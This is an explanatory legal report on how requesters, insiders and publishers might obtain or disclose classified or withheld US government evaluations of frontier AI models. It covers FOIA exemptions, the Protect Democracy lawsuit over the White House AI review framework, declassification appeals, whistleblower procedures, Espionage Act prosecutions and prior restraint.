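Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. It may protect NSA records more strongly than classification does. A 1959 law exempts the agency from disclosing information about its activities, and courts have applied that law without asking whether release would do harm. The NSA could use the law to withhold a benchmark score that was never classified or has been declassified. The Atomic Energy Act protects nuclear weapons data in a similar way.

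Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that a company need not show that release would damage its competitive position. The information is protected if the company keeps it private and, at least in that case, the government had promised confidentiality. CAISI's agreements with developers contain such promises. Agencies generally notify a company before they release its information, and the company can sue to block the release.

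Whether Exemption 4 covers a score is less clear, because the government produces the score itself. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans to banks, reasoning that the Fed had generated the details by lending rather than obtaining them from the borrowers. A requester could argue that CAISI likewise generates a score by testing. The developer would answer that the score reveals something about an unreleased product it had supplied in confidence.

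Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, legal advice and confidential communications with the President. The deliberation privilege protects opinions and drafts that precede a decision, so it covers a tester's draft conclusion about risk much more clearly than a measured result or a final policy. Since 2016, agencies withholding such material have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from releasing it.

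Presidential privilege is harder to defeat. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* describes a separate lawsuit over a legal memo on military strikes against boats. The judge rejected the government's claims of attorney-client and deliberative privilege but was still considering the claim of presidential privilege.

### Why judges defer on classification

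In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that FOIA did not allow judges to question whether a document was properly classified. Congress amended the law the next year, over President Ford's veto, so that judges decide that question for themselves and may read the documents in private.

The legislators who negotiated that change also said that judges should give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn explanation, and courts have since made this central to the test. A judge will normally accept a classification if the explanation is reasonably detailed and plausible and nothing in the record contradicts it or suggests bad faith. The judge does not weigh the public's interest in the finding against the expected damage.

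Courts usually justify deferring to the executive on the ground that judges lack the expertise to predict damage to national security and cannot see how one harmless fact might combine with others. In one case, an environmental law group requested a one-page document on the US position in a trade negotiation. A trial judge found the government's explanation for withholding it neither logical nor plausible and ordered its release, but the appeals court reversed the decision in 2013.

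A requester seeking an AI model's score could cite CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which includes a hacking score for Claude Mythos Preview. That would be unusually good evidence against an agency's claim that releasing a similar score for another American model would damage national security. The agency would have to explain why the two cases differ, but it could probably find an explanation that a deferential judge would accept, such as that the newer model was more dangerous or that the test resembled the classified one.

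### When an agency will not confirm that a record exists

Sometimes an agency refuses to say whether it has the requested records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. Courts allow this answer if the existence of the records is itself exempt information.

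The closest precedent for AI testing is a case that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, lost in 2012. It had asked the NSA about its dealings with Google after hackers attacked the company. The appeals court in Washington relied on the 1959 law in accepting the NSA's refusal to confirm or deny any relationship. The agency could probably respond the same way to a request for its test results on a named frontier model.

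Such a refusal fails if the government has officially acknowledged the information. In 2013 the same court rejected the CIA's refusal to confirm that it had any records about drone strikes, because the President and other senior officials had discussed the strikes publicly. Disclosure by somebody else does not count, so Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI had submitted a model would not bind the NSA. Senator Warner's remark about what the NSA's head had told him most likely would not either.

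Agencies also refuse to confirm whether records exist in matters outside national security. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI's Stonewalling over Payments* (2026) complains that the FBI refused to confirm whether it had records of payments to social media companies. The group requested the records in January 2023 and was still seeking a ruling in June 2026.

### *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*

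In the main FOIA case on AI testing, the requester asked about the rules for the tests but not for any results. On 7 August 2026 the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had forced Anthropic's models offline in June.

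Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) listed six categories of records. Three covered the voluntary testing framework's full text, the companies involved and its legal basis. The other three covered the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the June 2026 order.

ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. OSTP asked the group to deliver its request by another method. The other two agencies did not answer the request for faster treatment within the ten days the law allows. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal court in Washington and asked for an injunction.

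The June 2026 order describes the benchmarking process as classified but does not say so of the framework, and an unnamed White House official accepted in August that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) therefore asked for the framework and expressly excluded the benchmarks and thresholds. The group had a much easier case than if it had requested a score, because it hoped to avoid Exemption 1 altogether.

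Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) also argued that the records would soon lose their value, because new models were passing through the framework every few weeks or months. Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to renew the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE's information-sharing depends on, and California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. The group proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records, with an index of anything withheld, by 30 September.

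OSTP produced the first documents quickly, releasing 132 pages by 15 September, nearly all redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement that month. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to four categories: the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*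 (2026) summarised the index that came with the letter:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

None of the entries described terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

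The government's case is weakest for the framework itself. ONCD now treats it as classified, although the White House official had described it as unclassified in August. The letter warned of "grave damage to national security", a phrase that matches none of the three levels of harm in Obama's order. That wording alone is unlikely to decide the case, but the change of position might. Officials may have classified the document after the request arrived, which the order allows only if someone senior enough took part, and a judge could ask for proof of that. The judge could also ask whether anyone without a clearance saw the text when officials went over it with companies in early August.

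The other two grounds for withholding the framework also fit awkwardly. For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose secrecy clause protects cyber threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. But officials wrote the framework, even if companies commented on a draft. Exemption 5 protects deliberation before a decision, but the framework was finished. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies cannot use this exemption to hide the rules they actually apply.

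The government has a much stronger case for withholding the draft order, because it is a draft, reflects legal advice and was meant for the President. But it is the only record ONCD offered on the legal authority for the two programmes, so the public still has no official explanation of that authority. Legal analysis is often hard to obtain. In Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026), a researcher recounts asking in 2022 for the Justice Department's analysis of whether a central bank digital currency would need new legislation. The department refused on grounds of privilege, and his lawsuit was dismissed in 2026.

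For the 28 messages, ONCD argued that the names of the trusted partners came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence, which is a reasonable claim under Exemption 4. But the government also cleared those partners for access, so a judge might see the resulting list as partly the government's own decision.

The Information reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. But an agreement to search for records and answer by a certain date would not normally oblige an agency to release them, so the refusal alone does not show that the government broke the agreement. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. If neither side gives way, the government will have to defend its claims with sworn statements, and the judge can read the seven-page framework privately.

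### The White House's reasons for not publishing

Before the lawsuit, the administration said little about why it was withholding an unclassified document. The official who accepted in August that the framework was unclassified added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. That is a good reason to withhold the benchmark, but Protect Democracy had not requested it.

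The Next Web made a better case for the administration than officials had made publicly, arguing that a published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what the government does and does not check. The same article countered that the government could publish who conducts a review and on what timetable without revealing the tests. If the seven pages describe the review in general terms, publishing them would give an attacker very little, but if they list the abilities that trigger scrutiny, the government's concern is more serious.

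Secrecy may also undermine the framework's purpose. The administration told a handful of companies on 4 August that it would not release the text, and Semafor reported worries in the industry that other companies would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about.

### Asking for declassification

Mandatory declassification review applies only to classified information. The requester must describe a document well enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. The document must not be in intelligence files that Congress has exempted from search, and its contents must not be the subject of a pending lawsuit. Agencies can decline if they reviewed the same information within the past two years. A requester cannot pursue FOIA and declassification review for the same document at the same time.

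The agency that classified the information then reviews it line by line and must release whatever no longer meets classification standards, unless another law protects it. A dissatisfied requester can appeal within the agency, and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), a six-member body that also hears challenges from cleared staff. Under the rules in place before ISOO revised the appeal procedures in August 2026, a requester could also go to the panel if the agency had not answered within a year.

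The panel judges the classification for itself. Its members come from agencies that handle secrets, which seems to make them more confident than judges about rejecting weak claims for secrecy. By ISOO's annual counts, the panel released additional text in roughly seven out of ten documents it decided from 1996 into the 2010s. That rate probably overstates the chances of getting an AI finding released, because historians and researchers brought many of the appeals, often over decades-old documents for which the case for secrecy had weakened.

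Appeals are also slow. In 2015 the panel released a 1990 report on a Soviet war scare of the early 1980s, more than ten years after the National Security Archive, a private research group, first requested it. In the 2010s the panel typically decided a few dozen appeals a year. At that pace, its current backlog of more than 1,200 would take over two decades to clear. ISOO's new procedures may speed up appeals, but they would have to be dramatically faster to help anyone seeking information about a model still in use.

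An agency head who loses can appeal the panel's decision to the President through the National Security Advisor, and the information stays classified in the meantime. Because the panel exists to advise and assist the President, a requester who loses cannot ask a court to review its decision. The requester can still start again under FOIA, where a judge would apply the deferential test.

Records requests and declassification appeals are least useful when the President personally objects to a disclosure. They are more likely to work when an agency has classified something out of habit and nobody in the White House cares about it, which may be true of a large share of old test results.

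### Which parts of a finding each route could reach

| Part of the finding | FOIA request | Declassification review |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Very unlikely | Only after the test is obsolete; nuclear weapons data fall under separate rules |
| Threshold | Unlikely while the NSA uses it | Possible once the NSA replaces it |
| Method | Possible in outline for CAISI, unlikely for the NSA | Possible in outline |
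| Score | Best chance is a CAISI score for a model already on sale | Possible for old models |
| Conclusion | Possible if final, unlikely if a draft | Possible, probably with cuts |
| Decision | The most promising part, especially letters and directives to companies | Only if the document is classified |

Only a FOIA request could reach an unpublished CAISI report with no classification marking, since there would be nothing to declassify. The request would also be unusually strong, because CAISI has published similar reports on Chinese models, its measured results are not deliberative, and Commerce has no counterpart to the 1959 law that lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. The agency's best remaining argument would be that the report contains the developer's confidential information, but that argument is weaker for a model that customers can already test. The agency could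 also try to classify the report after receiving the request, as Obama's order permits.

An NSA finding is much harder to obtain. Even if the panel declassified a score, the NSA could cite the 1959 law to withhold it. Requesters would also struggle to name the right document, because agencies do not publish a list of classified AI evaluations. A FOIA suit could help by producing an index, as Protect Democracy's did, but only if the agency admitted that it had records.

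Some records can't be obtained by either route. FOIA covers only records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls, so it doesn't cover the test results of a developer or independent evaluator unless they give the government a copy. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the raw data of a federally funded diabetes study were not agency records because the government had never obtained them from the researchers. If government testers only viewed a result on a developer's system, their notes may be the only agency record of it.

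FOIA also does not apply to the White House Office or the National Security Council, and declassification review excludes information from the sitting President or the White House staff. FOIA does cover ONCD and OSTP, which is why Protect Democracy could sue them. It also covers agencies' copies of White House messages, although the presidential privilege may protect them. It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Force counts as an agency. If it does not, requesters would have to seek its records from the departments its members run.

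Congress exempted itself from FOIA, and that exemption can cover copies of its records that agencies hold. After the Senate Intelligence Committee sent its full report on CIA interrogation to several agencies, the American Civil Liberties Union requested it from them. The appeals court in Washington ruled in 2016 that the report was still a congressional record because the committee had made clear that it intended to keep control of it. If a committee wrote its own study of the NSA's AI tests and sent it to the NSA on the same terms, a requester could not obtain it through FOIA from either one.

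## What happens to insiders and publishers who disclose without permission

Even if a records request fails because the agency will not admit that it has the record, the people who ran the test know what it found. A tester who believes that the agency is hiding a dangerous result can use the reporting channels that Congress created for classified information, or can go to the press and risk prison. The lawful channels lead only to inspectors general and congressional committees, so even a successful report does not inform the public until a committee votes to publish the findings or the executive declassifies them.

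### The "urgent concern" procedure

Most testers would begin with a supervisor, who can quickly correct an honest mistake. If the supervisor is part of the problem, the tester can go to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within and answers to both its head and Congress. The statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§416 Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* lets an NSA employee choose among the inspectors general of the Defense Department, the NSA and the Intelligence Community. The last of these sits in the office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI).

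Since December 2024, the law has treated a disclosure of classified information to one of these inspectors general as authorised even if the discloser lacks the right clearance, provided they follow the security rules. This could help a CAISI scientist who came across an NSA secret during a joint evaluation.

To get a complaint to Congress, an intelligence employee can invoke the "urgent concern" procedure. PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* sets out the current steps:

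1. The employee reports to the inspector general in writing and confirms an intention to inform Congress.
2. The inspector general has 14 days from that confirmation to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. The inspector general sends the complaint and the decision to the DNI.
4. The DNI has seven days to forward both to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
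5. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first notify the DNI and obtain directions on how to do so securely.

A complaint made through the Defense Department's or the NSA's inspector general follows the same timetable, except that the head of that organisation takes the DNI's place.

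An urgent concern is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and "not a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". A tester's belief that the NSA ought to publish a score is only a difference of opinion. A false statement to Congress, or a wilful withholding of a material fact from it, is also an urgent concern, so a tester who knows that the agency told the committees a model failed a test it had passed has a much better case.

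### Where the executive has stopped complaints

In 2019 the procedure broke down at the fourth step. On 12 August an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, found that the complaint was credible and an urgent concern, and sent it to the acting DNI on 26 August. The DNI's office then asked the Justice Department whether it had to forward the complaint.

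On 3 September the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) that the complaint was not an urgent concern. It reasoned that an urgent concern must relate to an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority, whereas this complaint was about a diplomatic call by the President, who is not part of the intelligence community. It thought the matter should be referred to the Justice Department. The federal inspectors general protested through their council, CIGIE, that the opinion "effectively overruled" Atkinson. Congress received the complaint in late September, after Atkinson had told the committees that it existed and the dispute had become public.

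The complainant had no right to deliver it in the meantime. The direct route in step 5 is available only if the inspector general doubts a complaint or mishandles it, and Atkinson had done neither. It was therefore easier for the DNI to stop a complaint the inspector general believed than one he rejected. That gap remains, although a complainant may now tell the committees that a complaint exists and when it was filed.

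In 2022 Congress gave the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, so the Justice Department could not simply repeat its 2019 opinion. It could still object that laws requiring subordinate officials to give Congress classified information are unconstitutional, an argument its lawyers mentioned in 2019 but did not rely on. The employee could not ask a judge to intervene, because the statute bars judicial review of what the DNI or the inspector general does under this procedure.

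A later complaint stalled at the fifth step. In spring 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that, for political purposes, officials had restricted a highly classified report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. The employee's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026) described what followed in a letter to the DNI's general counsel. On 4 June the acting inspector general found that the allegations would amount to an urgent concern if true, but could not determine whether they were credible. On 6 June the employee asked for directions on contacting Congress. The DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, had provided none by 11 February 2026, despite at least monthly reminders from the inspector general's office.

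Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing and had some grounds for doing so. The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, had concluded on 9 June 2025 that one of the two allegations did not appear credible. KRDO reported that her successor, Christopher Fox, told Congress the underlying intelligence was the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a complaint. Gabbard's general counsel pointed out that the law sets no deadline for giving directions. Congress did not see the complaint until February 2026, according to Nextgov's *Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026), and then only the Gang of Eight could read it, and they could not take notes.

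Few complaints reach Congress through this channel. The inspector general's office received seven in the six months to March 2026 and had sent none to Congress, according to IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The inspector general found that three were not urgent concerns, which ends the procedure and leaves the employee no direct route to Congress. Two came from people with no standing to use the procedure, one complainant withdrew, and one case remained open. The complaints that the office described in detail may well have been weak.

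Using the channel can also put people at risk years later. Trump fired Atkinson in 2020. In April 2026 Gabbard asked the Justice Department to investigate both him and the 2019 whistleblower, according to CBS News' *Gabbard sends criminal referrals to DOJ for whistleblower and watchdog*. Her office did not specify any crime, and the documents she had released contained no direct evidence of one. Representative Jim Himes predicted that the referral would come to nothing but would discourage others from approaching Congress.

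### Four people who know the same finding

Suppose four people know that a model can take control of industrial equipment and believe that officials are hiding this from Congress. Their protection depends mostly on who employs them.

| Person | Lawful recipients of a classified finding | Who reviews a claim of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI employee | An inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel; Congress, in some cases | Office of Special Counsel, then the Merit Systems Protection Board and the courts |
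| NSA employee | Supervisors, inspectors general, and the intelligence committees through the procedure above | Inspectors general, with no ordinary route to court |
| Contractor to an intelligence agency | Largely the same as for an NSA employee | Inspectors general |
| Developer's employee | An inspector general; other routes only if the employee also counts as a contractor | For a classified finding, often nobody |

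The CAISI employee has the best legal protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civil servants, including those at the Commerce Department, and protects them when they reasonably believe that a disclosure shows a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee may take a classified finding to Congress only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. A finding that Commerce marked Secret could qualify, but one that the NSA marked could not.

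A 2012 amendment also protects federal employees who disclose efforts to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" research or technical information, if they reasonably believe the censorship will cause one of those harms or break the law. This provision fits the 2026 halt on CAISI's reports better than any other, but an employee would have to show more than a change in publication policy.

Enforcement of these rights is less secure than their wording. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation, and a member of the board that hears appeals. The Office of Personnel Management has since proposed a nondisclosure form for all federal employees. Senator Chuck Grassley objected that the form lacked the full, legally required notice of employees' right to go to Congress, an inspector general or the Special Counsel (Capitol Releases' *Grassley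 Takes Action to Ensure Federal Employees Know Their Whistleblower Rights*).

Some courts have required employees who report problems as part of their ordinary work to prove actual retaliation, which is harder than showing that the disclosure contributed to their punishment. A bill by Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden would apply the easier test to everyone, according to Capitol Releases. The outcome matters to model testers whose job is to report dangers.

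The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the NSA. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (DeVine, 2019) describes how Congress put separate protections for intelligence employees into statute in 2014 and addressed gaps for contractors in 2018. Under these rules, an inspector general investigates, and an employee who loses can ask for a review by a panel of inspectors general. In one six-month period, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community completed six reprisal investigations, partly substantiated one, and had 28 requests for review panels under evaluation. Some of the rejected claims were surely unfounded, but an employee deciding whether to speak up would notice how few were substantiated.

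Cleared engineers at an AI company may be bound by the secrecy rules but unable to use the urgent-concern procedure. One of the two complainants without standing worked for a defence contractor that did not count as a contractor to an intelligence agency, and an AI company that lends the NSA a model under a voluntary framework might not count as one either.

### *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*

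Government employees sometimes have a right to disclose information directly to the press. The Supreme Court clarified that right in 2015, in a case about unclassified information that an agency wanted to withhold from the public.

In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned its air marshals, who guard flights while armed, of a possible hijacking plot. Within days it texted them that it was cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas. Robert MacLean, a marshal, thought this was dangerous and illegal. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office without result, then told a reporter. The story provoked criticism in Congress, and the TSA restored the missions. In 2006, after learning that MacLean was the source, the agency fired him for disclosing "sensitive security information", an unclassified category that its regulations protected.

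The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law". The government argued that TSA regulations counted as law, but the Supreme Court disagreed, 7 to 2. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same provision, so "law" alone had to mean a statute. The aviation security statute did not itself prohibit the disclosure, because it only told the agency to write regulations.

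*MacLean* matters most for CAISI reports that are unclassified but withheld. Because an instruction from the Commerce Department or the National Cyber Director to stop publishing is not a statute, a CAISI employee who reasonably believed that a suppressed report showed a substantial and specific danger to public safety could give it to a newspaper and, if dismissed, claim the Act's protection. A high hacking score alone would not be enough, since a model kept inside the laboratory may pose no specific danger to the public. The danger is probably specific if the model is already on sale without adequate safeguards.

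The protection in *MacLean* has two limits. The Trade Secrets Act may well count as a statute that specifically prohibits disclosure, so the employee would be much safer disclosing the danger than the developer's technical details. The Whistleblower Protection Act also doesn't protect public disclosure of information that an executive order requires to be secret. Roberts pointed out that the President could use such an order to address the government's security concerns. *MacLean* would not protect the employee if officials had properly classified the CAISI report before the disclosure.

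### Staff at AI developers

No comparable federal law protects a company's employees, and the company can use contracts to silence them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Most existing laws protect private employees only if they report certain kinds of lawbreaking, and a model's dangerous abilities may not be illegal.

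Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill much of that gap. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or company managers about violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would also bar companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. It would not protect an employee who gave a finding to the press.

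The bill has wide support but had not passed by November. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the proposal's best chance of a vote. If no version passes by early January, the proposal will lapse with the current Congress and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

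The House's Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, offered weaker protection. Its whistleblower section covered only reports of violations of federal law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would not have protected an engineer who reported that managers had lawfully ignored an alarming test result. The sponsors have since split the draft into 11 bills. In July the House Science Committee approved those assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

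California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

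California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. A developer's own evaluators clearly qualify, but a salesperson who read their report would not. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and a state cannot authorise anyone to disclose federal secrets. SB 53 is therefore useful to eligible employees who disclose the developer's own test findings, but gives almost no protection for disclosing the NSA's.

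Congress could weaken even this. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and DLA Piper thought that could include California's. Transformer reported in December that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's safety provisions, would leave stronger state laws in place.

### Criminal penalties for insiders

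A tester who gives a classified finding to a journalist loses all these protections. The main risk is prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which applies to leaks as well as spying. Section 793 makes it a crime for someone with access to information "relating to the national defense" to wilfully give it to a person not entitled to receive it. If the tester leaks information rather than a document, prosecutors must also prove that the tester had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is ten years for each count.

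Section 793 predates the modern classification system and does not mention classification. In principle it could cover an unclassified CAISI report, but courts have generally applied it only to information the government closely holds, and juries might doubt that an unmarked report met that test. A developer's private finding is even harder to fit within the statute. The developer would be more likely to sue the employee, or to ask prosecutors to treat the leak as theft of trade secrets.

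Section 798, added in 1950, is narrower and harsher. It covers classified information about codes, cryptographic systems and communications intelligence (the interception of other people's messages). It applies to anyone who knowingly and wilfully discloses such information to an unauthorised person or "publishes" it, and prosecutors need not prove that the leaker expected harm. A federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that a defendant cannot avoid conviction by showing that the information should not have been classified. A tester who leaked an NSA result could therefore be guilty even if officials had classified it to avoid embarrassment, in violation of Obama's order.

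Section 798 does not cover every AI finding the NSA produces. It would clearly cover a test of whether a model can break an encryption method used by a foreign government, but probably not a test of whether the model can take over a water plant's controllers, unless the result revealed how the agency intercepts communications. Section 798 does not prohibit giving information to a congressional committee that lawfully demands it, which is another reason for a tester to wait for a subpoena.

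Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who discloses nuclear secrets, which the Act calls Restricted Data, with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intended that result. Government employees and contractors who knowingly disclose such data to an unauthorised person, without that intent or belief, commit a lesser offence punishable by a fine. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, so a tester could break this law by publishing a model's correct answer about a warhead, even if no official had seen the answer.

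None of these laws has a public-interest defence. Defendants cannot be acquitted by proving that the disclosure exposed wrongdoing or saved lives, and judges usually keep such evidence from the jury. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, could not explain at his trial in 1973 why he had copied them. The judge dismissed the case over government misconduct, which included a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. A judge can still give a shorter sentence to a defendant who had a good motive.

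Most people convicted of leaking to the press have received far less than the maximum:

| Person | What prosecutors said the person leaked or kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Drake, NSA executive | Kept documents after criticising a wasteful surveillance programme | Charges collapsed; probation for a misdemeanour (2011) |
| Stephen Kim, State Department contractor | The contents of one report on North Korea | 13 months (2014) |
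| Jeffrey Sterling, former CIA officer | An operation against Iran's nuclear programme | 42 months (2015) |
| Terry Albury, FBI agent | Documents on how the bureau recruits informants and investigates | 48 months (2018) |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | One report on Russian hacking around the 2016 election | 63 months (2018) |
| Daniel Hale, former intelligence analyst | Documents on drone strikes | 45 months (2021) |

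Winner's case is the closest to a leaked AI evaluation, since it concerned a single NSA document about a threat to civilian systems. Her five-year term was a record for such a leak at the time. Much larger leaks have brought longer sentences. A court-martial sentenced Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst who sent hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, to 35 years, of which she served about seven.

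Prosecution is rare, because investigators often cannot identify the source and a trial may reveal more secrets. Loss of a security clearance is much more common, and in this field it can end a career. The agency can revoke a clearance without a criminal conviction, and under *Egan* judges will not normally second-guess the decision. Since 2014 a statute has forbidden agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, but it does not protect unauthorised leaks. A leaker who signed a nondisclosure agreement may also lose any earnings from the disclosure, as Frank Snepp did.

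### Stopping publication in advance

Publishers have much stronger protection, at least before they publish. On 13 June 1971 *The New York Times* began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, and the government obtained a court order to stop it. *The Washington Post* then began its own series. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. A short unsigned opinion held that any order forbidding publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", and that the government had not overcome it.

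All nine justices wrote separately in the Pentagon Papers case, so it produced no agreed test. Justice Potter Stewart's opinion is the one usually cited. He would have allowed an order blocking publication only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justice William Brennan required something comparable to revealing the position of a troopship at sea. Justice Thurgood Marshall stressed that Congress had refused to give the President power to obtain such orders.

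Stewart's test would treat the parts of an AI finding very differently. A newspaper that had learned only that a frontier model could attack industrial controllers should win easily, since the harm would depend on many later steps by other people. Working exploit code for a controller that thousands of plants use, with no patch available, would come much closer to the troopship example, as would a tested protocol for making a dangerous pathogen more transmissible. Even then, the government would have to persuade the judge that the damage was nearly certain.

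*United States v. The Progressive* is the closest a court has come to deciding a case of this kind. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the result was still Restricted Data. Unlike the Espionage Act, the Atomic Energy Act expressly lets the Attorney General ask for an injunction, which answered Justice Marshall's objection in the Pentagon Papers case that Congress had not authorized one.

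Judge Robert Warren granted the order in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build the weapon faster. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would infringe the magazine's freedom to publish, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. He concluded that the case met Stewart's standard. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

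The injunction kept Morland's text out of print for six months, but it failed because other people could work out the same facts. During the case, a researcher searching the open shelves of the Los Alamos library found a weapons report that the government had declassified by mistake. AI findings will probably be even harder to contain, because anyone with access to the model can run a similar test. The ruling also has little direct force, because it came from a single trial judge and no higher court reviewed it.

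### The publisher's position after release

Prosecutors may still be able to bring charges after a publisher wins the right to publish. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Byron White wrote that the newspapers might still face criminal prosecution, and he pointed to section 798, which explicitly mentions publishing. No American news organisation has been convicted under the Espionage Act for publishing a secret, but the government has sometimes come close to prosecuting one. In 1942 it sought charges against the *Chicago Tribune* over a story suggesting that the Navy knew of Japanese plans at Midway in advance, but the grand jury refused to indict.

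The best precedent for publishers is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). The Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public controversy, because he had no part in recording it. But the call concerned a local teachers' union, and courts may well treat military secrets differently.

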